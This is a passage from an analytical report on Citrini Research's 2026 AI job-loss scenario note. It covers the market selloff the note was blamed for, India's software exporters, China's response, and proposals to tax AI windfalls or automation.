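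Investors may also want a story for its own sake. The investment strategist Joachim Klement has cited a finding from the Ifo Institute, a German economic research center, that investors value the narrative that comes with a forecast more than the forecast itself. This would help explain why professionals could be interested in a note that gave no probability and carried a disclaimer that it was not a prediction. Unlike a bare forecast of 10.2% unemployment, a story gives them events to watch for, such as a ServiceNow report that mentions canceled licenses.

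Another essay, Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening*, had gone viral about two weeks before Citrini's note. Four days before Citrini published, Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that Shumer's 4,783-word essay offered no hard evidence that AI would soon put millions of professionals out of work, and concluded that AI was "trading on vibes and anecdotes". According to The Spokesman-Review, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank similarly thought Citrini's note relied more on narrative and emotion than on evidence, though he added that it might still turn out to be right.

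It is harder to show that stories about AI affect share prices in general. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they described, then tested whether shares more exposed to each kind earned different returns. The results varied by kind of risk. The study put job losses in a broad category that also included inequality and environmental damage, and it suggests that stories in this category may affect companies in ways that cancel out. Its data end before the AI scare trade began.

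Some commentators worried that such stories could themselves damage the economy. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zandi, whose estimate of high earners' spending supports part of the scenario, warned that falling share prices could hurt an already vulnerable economy. According to the CHRO Association, an organization for personnel chiefs, the analyst Rupak Ghose asked whether a single newsletter's power to drive down a sector's shares was now a bigger threat to market stability than AI.

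### The Martian broadcast

Krugman used Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast to explain how an essay without news could move share prices. He argued that Americans in October 1938 were ready to panic because the economy had just relapsed and war was approaching in Europe. Investors in February 2026 were uneasy about the new tariffs, the suspended trade deal with the European Union and a possible attack on Iran. On this account, the note triggered the selling, but the existing unease was more the cause, and a calmer market might have ignored the note.

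Historians doubt, however, that the panic of 1938 was as large as Krugman assumes. A 1940 study estimated that about six million people heard the broadcast and that more than a million of them were frightened. But in 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic, partly to discredit radio, which was taking their advertising. They cited a ratings service that telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only about 2% listening to the play.

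If they are right, Krugman's comparison works differently from how he intended. Some listeners were frightened, but reporters turned scattered incidents into a national event with one dramatic cause. Financial journalists may have done the same when they connected the Dow's 822-point fall to the note. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) observed that the note had gone viral before it was "suddenly cited as the catalyst".

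### What the authors stood to gain

Alap Shah, the note's co-author, said his investment firm, Lotus, held short positions against businesses exposed to AI. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. On the Monday, a $1 million short position in DoorDash would have gained $66,000. Shah therefore had a financial interest in persuading people that such businesses were in trouble, although he may equally have taken the positions because he believed they were.

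Lotus's quarterly filings leave out short positions, so they can't show how much the firm gained. They show that it sold all of its shares in 135 companies and funds during the first quarter of 2026, according to Blarkad. The largest sales included the clothing retailers Victoria's Secret and Abercrombie & Fitch, at about $7 million each. Its largest purchase was $7.7 million of a fund that invests in chipmakers. These trades fit a scenario in which shoppers cut back while Nvidia posts record revenues. But the filings don't give the dates of the trades, so Lotus may have made them well before or well after the note.

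Investors who publish research against companies they have shorted face the same conflict of interest. One of them, Muddy Waters, prominently warns readers that it aims to start closing most of its position, "possibly all", as soon as a report comes out. It added those two words after prosecutors charged another short seller, Andrew Left, with securities fraud in 2024, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. The warning matters because a short seller can profit from the first day's fall even if the research later proves wrong.

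Citrini had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and its portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and the chip companies Macronix and MediaTek, according to the financial news site Oninvest. Van Geelen admitted that the portfolio wasn't built for a financial crisis and said that people had criticized his firm for being too optimistic. Its holdings fit the boom in the first part of the scenario, but a crash like the scenario's in November 2027 would probably hurt them badly.

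Citrini's more obvious reward was publicity, since it sells subscriptions. Yet van Geelen regretted making the note free and thought the market's sensitivity to such topics had reached a critical point, according to GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026). On Odd Lots, he gave the 10–15% estimate that the note had lacked. Putting that figure at the top of the note might have made it less frightening, though 10–15% is still a large risk for an investor to ignore. In April, Citrini (2026) wrote that its hypothetical scenarios also occasionally brought death threats, "only semi-credible ones".

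## India's software exporters and China's worries about jobs

Citrini's crisis also spreads abroad and hurts India most. Indian companies write and maintain software for foreign clients, and Citrini says these services earn over $200 billion a year because an Indian developer costs a fraction of an American one. In the scenario, an AI agent soon costs little more than the electricity it uses, so that advantage disappears. Clients cancel contracts with Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys and Wipro faster and faster through 2027. The rupee falls 18% against the dollar in four months. By early 2028 India is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency.

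These job losses would reduce American demand less than layoffs of American workers would. Programmers laid off by a New York bank spend less in New York, but if the bank cancels a contract with a company in Bengaluru, it keeps the savings while most of the lost wages and spending are in India. Cancelled Indian contracts would therefore add little to the displacement spiral in the United States.

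### How software pays for imports

India buys far more goods from abroad than it sells there, and it needs foreign currency to pay for its imports. Much of that currency comes from selling services abroad and from Indians working overseas who send money home. The current account adds these flows together. The table, in billions of dollars, uses figures from the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026).

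| Net receipts, year to March | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | −286.9 | −337.3 |
| Services | +188.8 | +216.6 |
| Investment income and similar payments | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Money sent home and other transfers | +123.5 | +143.6 |
| Current account | −22.9 | −25.2 |

Citrini Research wrongly describes software as the largest contributor to India's current account surplus. India had a deficit in both years, although it had a surplus of $7.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the note came out. Citrini's figure for software exports is sound. Sahi, an Indian broker, puts these exports at $224 billion in the year to March 2025, more than half of India's services exports.

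In the scenario, India's services surplus "evaporated". If nothing else changed, the current-account deficit would rise to about $242 billion a year, or roughly 6% of GDP. Foreigners would have to lend or invest that much every year, or the central bank would have to sell foreign currency reserves, so talks with the IMF would be quite plausible. Losing a quarter of software exports would raise the deficit to only about $81 billion, or 2% of GDP, which is what India ran in the third quarter of 2026 without a crisis.

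A falling rupee would also slow the decline. A developer earning 2 million rupees a year cost a foreign client about $22,000 at February's exchange rate and would cost about $18,000 after an 18% fall. Imports would become more expensive, so Indians would buy fewer of them. But cheaper developers would not help if an AI agent could do the whole job for the price of electricity.

### The selloff in Mumbai

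Indian investors had been selling software shares for weeks. On Monday 23 February, in trading that ended before New York opened, the Nifty IT index of ten software-services companies fell 1.4% while the broader Nifty 50 rose (Business Standard's *Quick Wrap* (2026)). On Tuesday the IT index fell by as much as 5.3%, the most since August 2023, and ThePrint's *Indian IT stock selloff deepens on AI scare after Citrini report* (2026) linked the fall to Citrini's note. The index closed down 4.7%, at its lowest level in 30 months (The Financial Express' *IT rout drags Indian markets* (2026)).

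By then the index had lost 21% in February. Rajeswaran (2026) reported for Reuters that its ten companies had lost $68.6 billion in market value, including $21.9 billion at TCS and $16.3 billion at Infosys. Coforge, which Citrini doesn't mention, fell the most, by 26.8%. The falls on Monday and Tuesday imply that the index had already lost about 16% before the note came out.

Foreign investors' trades followed the same pattern. They sold about 169 billion rupees of Indian IT shares in February, according to Ventura Securities (2026), and Rajeswaran's figures put about 110 billion of that in the first half of the month. They were net buyers of Indian shares as a whole, so the IT sales were not part of a wider retreat from India.

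Another plausible cause of Tuesday's fall was Anthropic's post about COBOL, which Thapliyal (2026) listed among the main reasons in *Nifty IT index crash today*. Application services, which include maintaining old software, typically bring in 40–70% of these companies' revenue, so the post described a threat to their existing work. The food-delivery company Eternal fell 6% the same day. The fund manager Aishvarya Dadheech told Bloomberg that investors were questioning such companies' high valuations more than their exposure to AI, although the fall would also fit Citrini's argument about DoorDash.

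The index recovered slightly but ended February down 19.5%, its worst month since 2008. India had few companies that gained from AI to offset these losses, whereas investors elsewhere in Asia were buying shares in makers of AI hardware. In Citrini's scenario, too, Taiwan and South Korea do well while India suffers.

### What the companies replied

Indian executives were already responding to similar predictions before Citrini published its scenario. In early February the industry association Nasscom called the fear that AI tools would bypass Indian companies "misplaced", according to PTI's *AI Redefines India Tech*. At a summit in Delhi later that month, there was much discussion of the American investor Vinod Khosla's view that the whole industry would cease to exist. K Krithivasan, the chief executive of TCS, expected engineers to spend less time writing code and more time on security and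 on adapting AI to each client's systems (Business Standard (2026)).

After the note came out, Krithivasan urged employees to embrace AI even if it reduced the company's revenue, Business Today (2026) reported. He was more candid than Nasscom, because he accepted that clients who need fewer hours of work may pay less. Around the same time, the brokerage Jefferies downgraded six Indian IT companies. It expected them to earn more from consulting and from connecting AI to clients' systems, and less from the long contracts to run and maintain software that had driven the industry's growth.

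Anand Mahindra, the chairman of the Mahindra Group, replied to the note on 26 February (Republic World's *Anand Mahindra's Counter To Citrini Report That Triggered Global IT Stock Sell-off* (2026)). He had a commercial interest in the question, since his group includes the software exporter Tech Mahindra.

### Revenue and hiring since February

So far, clients have mostly asked for lower prices instead of cancelling contracts. Dugar reported for Reuters in September that clients were demanding steep price cuts and that exporters were increasingly charging for results rather than hours. The Week's *Indian IT faces AI reset* (2026) cites ICICI Direct's estimate that AI will reduce revenue from traditional services by 2–3% a year. That is $4.5–6.7 billion on exports of $224 billion. India's net receipts from transfers, mostly money sent home by workers abroad, rose by $20 billion in the year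 to March 2026, so losses on this scale wouldn't endanger the rupee.

At TCS, for example, the change is showing up slowly in the accounts. In the year to March 2026, its revenue at constant exchange rates fell for the first time since it listed in 2004 (Free Press Journal). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 731.88 billion rupees, 11% more than a year earlier (Dutta (2026)). In dollars, revenue grew only 2.4%, to $7.64 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as 'Anti-AI' Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026). Most of the growth in rupees came from the weaker rupee.

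TCS's annualized revenue from AI services grew from $2.3 billion in early 2026 to $3.1 billion in the third quarter, just over 10% of the total (Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026)). But total annualized revenue grew by only about $0.7 billion over a full year, so the rest of the business probably shrank. The Core's *India's IT Bellwether TCS Paints An AI Future Its Books Don't Show* (2026) argues that much of the AI revenue comes from existing contracts that clients renewed at lower prices. If so, the growth in AI revenue is little evidence that TCS is winning new work.

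Other exporters had similarly modest results. At constant exchange rates, HCLTech grew 2.3% from the previous quarter and Infosys 1.2%, while Wipro didn't grow (EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026)). Investors had expected worse, and shares in 15 IT companies followed by BNP Paribas rose by a median of 5% after the results, though they had fallen about 23% earlier in the year. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports that the companies now expected a recovery in the year to March 2028, when India is negotiating with the IMF in Citrini's scenario.

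India's five largest software exporters added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS's decision to lay off nearly 20,000 people had lowered the 2025 figure. Most of the employees added in 2026 were recent graduates. Neeti Sharma, who runs the recruitment company TeamLease Digital, said companies were laying off more people with five to twelve years' experience than they were replacing, particularly in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. She said hiring for AI, cloud and security jobs was growing by about 16% a year, but the people losing their jobs often lacked the skills for those jobs.

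These workers come closest to Citrini's product manager, but so far there are too few of them to show up in India's external accounts. Net receipts from services rose to $53.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $50.9 billion a year earlier, and exports of computer services grew (IANS's *India's CAD dips to 2 per cent of GDP in July-September quarter* (2026)). The rupee had weakened by 5%, from about 91 to the dollar in February to about 96, the rate implied by TCS's results. The government's chief economic adviser, V Anantha Nageswaran, expected near-constant pressure on the balance of payments, but blamed rising imports and dependence on foreign commodities (Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026)).

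India's foreign reserves rose by $74.9 billion in the same quarter, mainly because Indians living abroad put a net $122.8 billion into Indian bank accounts, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. India owes this money to the depositors, so it is less secure than export income, but the inflow makes a dollar shortage unlikely soon. The cancellations in the scenario happen mostly in 2027, so the 2026 figures can't rule them out.

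### The note in China

China appears only twice in the note. Alibaba's Qwen provides the first shopping agent, and American conservatives warn that taxing AI computing "hands the lead to China". The note does not cover Chinese workers or Chinese demand.

Chinese readers were still interested. Ruohang Feng, a software developer, published an adaptation of Citrini and Shah's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) within days. A website for research reports posted a bilingual version, Citrini Research's *全球智能危机的发展进程及其后果* (2026), whose title means "the course of the global intelligence crisis and its consequences". The Chinese text reads like a machine translation. It leaves "incumbents" in English and translates "print" in "until this print", which meant ServiceNow's quarterly results, as the printing of a publication.

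The most official reply came from the economics desk of People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. *AI冲击就业?* (2026), or "AI's impact on employment?", accused Citrini of static thinking. Much like Citrini's other critics, it argued that weak demand would end the investment in AI, lower wages would make people worth hiring again, new technology would create jobs, and governments would step in. It said that in China, the market and the state together could adjust the economy and protect workers.

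In *The Paradox of Productivity Reconstruction in the AI Era*, Yao and Liu (2026) of Fudan University connected the note to a wider "substitution panic". They drew from it the warning that AI could undermine the economy unless people shared widely in the gains. As a sign that the market's fears had eased, they cited Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, up 73% from a year earlier. But this is weak evidence against the scenario, because Nvidia also reports record revenues in it while the rest of the economy declines. A columnist for City News Service, an English-language Chinese news site, responded with an example from medicine. The columnist's wife, a doctor, was planning to use AI to measure heart scans so that her team could spend more time interpreting them.

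The most detailed reply was *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, a parody by Bob Chen (2026), a venture capitalist and former government economist. Bob Chen imagines that China escapes the crisis because of the things its businesspeople complain about. Subscription software never caught on, so AI can't destroy it. Officials keep their information on paper or in their heads, where AI can't read it. Shopping agents fail because each big app blocks the others, and payment fees are already too low to be worth avoiding. Bob Chen estimates that only about 30 million of China's 740 million workers are in competitive, private-sector office jobs that AI could easily threaten.

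### Chinese jobs and prices

China was worried about jobs well before the note came out. The National Bureau of Statistics put urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9% in August 2025. About 12.2 million students graduated that year, and the Ministry of Education expected 12.7 million to graduate in 2026. Demand was also weak, with consumer prices flat in 2025 and factory prices down 2.6%. These figures don't show that AI had taken young people's jobs, but they explain why a story about unemployed office workers would alarm Chinese graduates.

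The Chinese government's policy is to spread AI quickly while limiting the harm to employment. In guidelines issued in August 2025, the State Council, the country's cabinet, called for AI throughout the economy and told officials to assess the risks to jobs and steer innovation towards uses that create work. On 7 January 2026, eight government bodies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages universities to train people who understand both. On 27 January, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised a policy document on AI and employment. Local budgets for 2026 included money for retraining and for keeping people in work.

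People's Daily presents these measures as a reason for confidence, but none of the ones it lists restricts layoffs or replaces the income of people who lose their jobs to AI. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, the economist Cai Fang recommends deeper changes to social welfare and household registration. The registration system ties many public services to where a person is registered, so someone who has moved to a city for work may get less help there after losing a job. Better benefits would also weaken the spiral, because people with a secure income don't have to cut their spending as sharply.

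### How the spiral would work in China

Household consumption is about 40% of GDP in China, compared with about 70% in the United States. A 10% fall in household spending would therefore directly reduce demand by 4% of GDP instead of 7%. The later rounds of the spiral would also be smaller, because Chinese households save more of their income and would cut spending less for each yuan of pay they lost.

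The earlier example of an economy that produces 100 shows the difference. There, workers spent 90 cents of each dollar and owners 40 cents, and a ten-point fall in the labor share reduced output to 86.5. Suppose that in a second economy workers spend 60 cents and owners 20 cents. Consumption starts at 42.4, and investment, government purchases and net exports make up the other 57.6. If that 57.6 doesn't change, the same fall in the labor share reduces output to

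57.6 ÷ (1 − 0.46 × 0.6 − 0.54 × 0.2) = 93.5.

Output falls by 6.5% instead of 13.5%. These spending rates are only illustrative, but the result holds generally, because high saving weakens each round.

The weak point is the assumption that the 57.6 stays unchanged. If Americans lose their jobs as the note describes, they will buy fewer Chinese goods, and Chinese factories will have less reason to invest. If the 57.6 also falls by a tenth, output drops to about 84, which is worse than in the American example, and China might suffer more from layoffs in California than from its own.

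The Chinese state has more ways to respond than the American government. It can order state-owned companies to keep their staff. It can also build more infrastructure and tell state banks to lend, so investment needn't fall just because private companies lose confidence. But companies that can't dismiss people may stop hiring, which protects a 45-year-old employee but hurts this year's graduates. And if the extra investment goes into factories whose goods households can't afford, it supports GDP for a while but pushes prices down further.

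## Alap Shah's call for a tax on AI windfalls

The day after the selloff, Alap Shah told Bloomberg TV that governments should consider taxing incremental or windfall gains from AI. Without such a tax, he said, rising unemployment would reduce consumption. He described a scenario in which companies cut 5% of white-collar workers within 18 months. According to the Taipei Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, he expected the effects to appear fastest in the United States because companies there can fire people more easily. He also thought automation had already led companies in China to hire too few people.

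Job losses on that scale would be serious but far smaller than those in the note. By Citrini's count, white-collar workers hold half of American jobs, so losing 5% of those positions would eliminate 2.5% of all jobs, or about four million. If none of the people who lost them found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.3% to about 6.7%, compared with 10.2% in the scenario. If the four million had earned $100,000 each, replacing half of their income would cost $200 billion a year.

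Shah didn't specify a tax rate, which companies would pay, or how the money would reach people who lost their jobs. Invezz (2026) reports that he named chipmakers, data centers and AI labs as the main winners from AI, so he presumably meant these companies. His own firm held many chip shares, so a tax on chipmakers would have cost it money.

### The American Prosperity Compact

Shah gives a more detailed plan in the third part of his essay series, *The Global Intelligence Crisis*. It proposes an "American Prosperity Compact" for managing job losses from AI, according to *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, a Hidden Forces podcast interview. Shah expects new corporate taxes and an AI dividend fund to become politically necessary as labor's share of income declines.

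*The Compact Is the Cage*, a hostile reply in the newsletter Man & Machine, describes two taxes in Shah's plan, a corporate value-added tax and a displacement tax that rises as companies replace workers with AI. The money would support displaced workers and finance a fund that sends every American a check. Shah models the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would also loosen occupational licensing and expand energy construction, the only parts the reply supports.

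Neither tax is a windfall tax. An ordinary value-added tax applies to a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies, which roughly equals its wages plus its profits, so companies owe it even if they made no unusual gain. It might appeal to Shah because it keeps raising money when income moves from wages to profits. For the imaginary tax-preparation firm that replaced most of its staff, a 10% value-added tax raises $100 from the firm before the change, and $90 from the firm plus $10 from its AI supplier afterwards. American payroll taxes take 15.3% of most wages, counting both the employer's and the employee's share, so their revenue would fall from about $99 to $49.

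### How a windfall tax works

A windfall tax applies only to profit above some normal level. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, explain that it targets the unusually high returns that come from market power, scarcity or a crisis. Suppose a chipmaker has invested $150 billion and its yearly profit rises from $20 billion to $30 billion. If the law treats 10% of the investment as a normal return and taxes the rest at 40%, the company owes

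0.40 × ($30 billion − 0.10 × $150 billion) = $6 billion.

The tax depends heavily on the choice of 10% as the normal return. At 12%, it would be $4.8 billion. If the government instead taxed the incremental gain, meaning the rise since the year before, the same company would owe 40% of $10 billion, or $4 billion. Shah mentioned both kinds of gain as if they were interchangeable. Taxing the increase is simpler because nobody has to decide what return is normal, but it misses gains from before the base year, and Nvidia's profits had already been growing fast for years when Shah spoke.

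A windfall tax at an ordinary rate could offset only part of the slump the note describes. In the earlier example of an economy that produces 100, the government had to move all ten points of lost labor income from owners back to workers to restore consumption. A 40% tax on those ten points would close two fifths of the gap.

### Separating AI profit from other profit

The tax is hardest to apply to a company that sells AI and also uses it in its other businesses. If a search company's profits rise after it adds AI to its advertising system, some of the increase may come from AI, some from a stronger economy and some from a rival's mistakes. Faivre and Cen suggest that companies could report the profits they attribute to AI, or that the law could require them to put their AI work into a separate subsidiary.

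A subsidiary doesn't remove the problem, because the company chooses what its businesses charge each other. Suppose the search company's AI subsidiary has $50 billion of capital, so its normal profit is $5 billion. It takes in $12 billion from outside customers, which just covers its costs, and also supplies AI to the advertising business. If it charges the advertising business $15 billion, it has an excess profit of $10 billion and owes $4 billion at a 40% rate. If it charges $5 billion, it owes nothing. The company as a whole earns the same before tax in both cases. Tax authorities already check these internal prices, usually by comparing them with what unrelated companies charge, but a company's most advanced AI may have no close equivalent on the market.

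The government could avoid the division by taxing every company's excess profits, whatever their source, but it would then also tax a drugmaker with a successful new medicine. Faivre and Cen mention another approach, relying on how companies advertise themselves. A firm that sells its product as AI would pay the tax on it, and would have a reason to stop exaggerating. But a company that cares more about the tax than the label could drop the word "AI".

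### A tax on each automated job

Even a perfectly measured windfall tax might raise little from the companies that lay people off. In the layoff model described earlier, seven companies pay each worker $100,000 and replace 65% of them with AI systems that cost $30,000 each. This saves $65,000 in wages per original job, but $19,500 of that goes to the AI supplier, $21,125 goes to fitting AI into the work, and lost sales offset another $22,750. Only $1,625 is left as extra profit, although workers are $45,500 poorer. Shah's list of winners makes more sense given that much more of the money goes to the supplier.

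A tax on profits also gives the seven companies no reason to lay off fewer people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a proportional tax takes the same share of the profit from every choice, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Exempting normal profits doesn't change this, since a company with more profit before tax still keeps more after it at any rate below 100%.

They propose charging employers for each task they automate. The correct charge in their model is

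ℓ(1 − 1/N),

where ℓ is again the industry's lost sales per automated job and N the number of companies. This is the part of the loss that falls on rivals, or $30,000 per job in the example. Each company then replaces 35% of its workers, as the seven would if they decided together.

Whether employers gain depends on what the government does with the money. If it returns the revenue to companies in equal lump sums, each ends up $6,125 ahead per original job, compared with $1,625 without the tax. If it keeps the money, each company is $4,375 worse off than if nobody had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather the government spend it on wage insurance and retraining for displaced workers. As those workers recovered more of their income, ℓ would shrink and the tax could fall with it.

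The tax can help even if the rate isn't exactly right. At $15,000, half the correct rate, companies would automate 50% of jobs, and lump-sum rebates would leave them $5,000 ahead, three quarters of the possible improvement. But the correct tax is higher if AI also produces more than the workers it replaces, because each company can then also gain by automating to take sales from its rivals.

Counting automated jobs is harder than calculating the rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could use payroll records, mandatory reports and audits of what companies buy. These records can show that a firm dismissed 100 people and bought AI, but a firm that doubles its sales without hiring anyone may have automated just as much work. New companies could avoid the tax by never employing people. In Citrini's scenario, competitors with hardly any staff undercut established software vendors,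 and a tax on replaced workers would widen those competitors' advantage.

### A tax on companies' use of AI

Faivre and Cen discuss taxing a simpler target, either companies' spending on AI or the number of tokens they use. The AI provider could collect the tax with each bill, as sellers in many countries already do with taxes on cloud services.

They suggest this tax partly to replace lost payroll tax. An employer pays 7.65% on most wages and nothing comparable on AI, so a worker with a $100,000 salary costs $107,650. A company would save money by choosing an AI system that cost $105,000, even though the system uses more resources than the salary alone. Payroll taxes also pay for pensions and health care, so the government loses revenue just as more people need help.

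To replace the full $15,300 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary, the government would have to tax a $30,000 AI system at 51%. The table compares a slightly lower rate with the other taxes, using the example of the seven companies. All dollar amounts are per original job, and workers' income excludes any of the revenue the government gives them.

| Tax | Jobs automated | Revenue | Workers' income |
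|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | – | $54,500 |
| 50% of the seven companies' extra profit | 65% | $813 | $54,500 |
| 50% of spending on AI | 50% | $7,500 | $65,000 |
| $30,000 per automated job | 35% | $10,500 | $75,500 |

The tax on AI spending does well in the model because every AI system there replaces a worker. In reality, the tax would also fall on companies whose employees use AI to do their jobs better. Uber, for example, would have owed tax on its engineers' entire AI budget.

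The tax also raises less as AI gets cheaper. In the note, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $2,400 a year. The government would lose about $27,500 in payroll tax, and a percentage tax on the agent's price would have to exceed 1,100% to replace it. A charge per token wouldn't fall with the price, but developers could respond by making models that need fewer tokens.

Companies could avoid a tax on AI purchases by running models on their own computers. Faivre and Cen think few ordinary businesses would build their own AI to escape a low tax. But a business doesn't need to build a model if it can download one for free and run it on rented servers. The government could also tax server time, or the electricity that data centers use. An electricity tax would cover AI that companies run for themselves, but it would also cover data centers that store family photographs, unless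 officials could distinguish electricity used for AI from electricity used for storage.

### Investment, relocation and small firms

The most common objection is that taxing AI would slow investment and productivity growth. In principle, a windfall tax does less harm than other taxes because it doesn't tax an investment that earns a normal return. But AI investments are risky, and investors may need a few large gains to cover many losses. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI labs. Nine fail and the tenth returns $15 billion, so the investor gains $5 billion overall. A 40% tax on the successful lab's profit above a 10% return would take $5.56 billion, more than the entire gain. If the tax applied instead to the combined profit above a 10% return on all ten investments, it would take $1.6 billion, and the investment would still have been worth making.

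According to *The Compact Is the Cage*, Shah answers that a "moderately higher rate will not meaningfully deter corporate investment" when the opportunities are so large. This argument is more convincing for a chipmaker whose earnings already far exceed what it needs to stay in business than for a lab that hasn't yet made a profit.

An automation tax is meant to slow the use of AI, so its supporters have to show that companies would otherwise automate too much. The layoff model gives a reason to think so, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that it understates what customers gain when AI produces more than a worker. Ramzanali (2026) offers a different defense in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue of options from Vanderbilt University, arguing that favorable tax rules already help pay for the AI boom, so some new taxes would only reduce an existing advantage.

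Companies could also move. *The Compact Is the Cage* argues that AI firms can incorporate anywhere and that one low-tax country would be enough to attract them. It points out that Shah himself calls for stronger global tax coordination. The risk is greatest for a tax on profits, which a company can shift by moving its patents and internal contracts to a foreign subsidiary. A tax on AI use is harder to escape this way because it can depend on where the customer is. An American hospital would owe the same tax whether it bought AI from a lab in California or Singapore, provided the foreign lab collected it.

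The reply also warns that small firms would suffer most because they can't afford tax departments. Governments can exempt them by setting a minimum profit or payroll. Faivre and Cen think small firms may find taxes easier to handle than other AI rules, since they already have accountants and file returns. But an exemption would encourage larger companies to split up to qualify.

### Taxing AI before the harm is clear

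The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* argues that widespread job loss is less certain than the government's budget problems, which lawmakers rarely mention in the debate. The evidence Meng and Chen reviewed could not show whether employers had turned the time AI saves into job cuts. This uncertainty matters because the formula for the automation tax can produce a subsidy instead. If people who lost $100,000 jobs found new ones at $110,000, automation would raise the industry's sales, and the correct policy for the seven companies would be a subsidy of about $4,300 per job.

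Supporters can reply that Congress might take years to pass a tax after the layoffs began. A law could instead set the rules now and apply them only if white-collar employment fell below a certain level. *The Compact Is the Cage* describes such automatic triggers in Shah's plan, though it warns about the power they would give officials. Employment also falls in ordinary recessions, so a trigger might tax AI during a slump that AI didn't cause. In that case, a windfall tax would do less damage than a tax on AI use, because companies without excess profits would owe nothing.

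Many tax specialists would avoid a special tax. Bunn and Muresiano, two analysts at the Tax Foundation, argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (2026) that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". The Tax Policy Center, a research group, prefers to strengthen taxes on income from capital, where it expects much of the gain from AI to go. ITEP, a research institute on tax policy, recommends ending several tax breaks for capital gains, a change it thinks the country needed even before AI. If an AI company's shares rise by $1 billion, their American owners generally owe no income tax on the increase until they sell.

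These changes would tax gains from AI without anyone having to define AI. They would also tax gains unrelated to AI, which is a drawback only if the purpose is to make AI companies pay. In *How to Tax AI Profits*, Poleg proposes putting part of the revenue from existing taxes on profits and capital gains into a national fund, much as Norway saves its oil income. The fund could help in a later slump, but the money saved wouldn't support spending now.

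Shah told Bloomberg that he wanted to cushion job losses and protect consumption. General taxes on capital income or value added could pay for that, and they would be harder to avoid than a tax on AI profits, because companies could choose which profits to label as AI profits. The case for a special tax is stronger if the government also wants fewer layoffs, but the tax would need to be on automation or the use of AI, since neither a windfall tax nor a general profits tax changes which jobs are profitable for a company to replace.

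## The laws imagined in the note and the proposals made in 2026

In Citrini Research's scenario, federal revenue in early 2028 is 12% below the Congressional Budget Office's projection. The narrator calls the revenue base "essentially a tax on human time", and companies now need less of that time. Layoffs also raise spending on benefits, which Congress designed for people between jobs rather than for people who may never earn their old salaries again. The narrator doesn't expect a federal default, because the government borrows in a currency it can print. States can't do that, and investors start to doubt the bonds of states that depend on income tax.

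The worry about states is plausible because fiscal rules keep their operating budgets close to balance (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). A state that loses revenue in a slump therefore usually has to cut services or raise taxes.

### How much federal revenue comes from wages

Individual income taxes supply about half of federal revenue, payroll taxes about a third, and the corporate income tax around a tenth. People owe individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and business profits as well as wages. If wages account for two thirds of what that tax raises, about two thirds of all federal revenue comes from wages, so the narrator's phrase is only a slight exaggeration.

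When income moves from workers to owners, the government doesn't lose all the tax on it, because owners pay tax too. Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate of the richest fifth of households at 25.9%. They assume about 15% for capital income from AI, partly because investors can defer tax on capital gains. If ten points of GDP moved from wages taxed at the first rate to capital income taxed at the second, the government would lose

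0.10 × (25.9% − 15%) = 1.1% of GDP.

Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP, so it would fall by a little over 6%. That is about half the shortfall in the scenario, and a slump could easily cause the rest. Federal revenue fell about 17% in fiscal year 2009.

The budget would probably improve if the economy kept growing, even if owners of capital took all the gains. In the most severe of Dynan and colleagues' four scenarios, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO projects, unemployment rises by two points, and another 4% of adults leave the labor force. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. After 30 years, federal debt is 126% of GDP, compared with 175% in CBO's projection. If the richest fifth earned the extra income partly as wages, debt would be 81%, because the government would collect more tax on it.

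These estimates may be too favorable. In their simplest scenario, debt improves by 39 points, 30 of them because spending grows more slowly than the economy under current law and CBO's methods. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow this, since it has kept most such spending roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. They also assume that demand keeps up with output. The budget crisis in the note therefore depends heavily on the slump, and would be much milder if AI only moved income from workers to owners.

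### The two invented laws

Citrini's fictional administration proposes a "Transition Economy Act" that would pay displaced workers directly, funded by borrowing and a tax on inference compute, the computing power used to run AI models rather than train them. The plan is still under discussion in June 2028.

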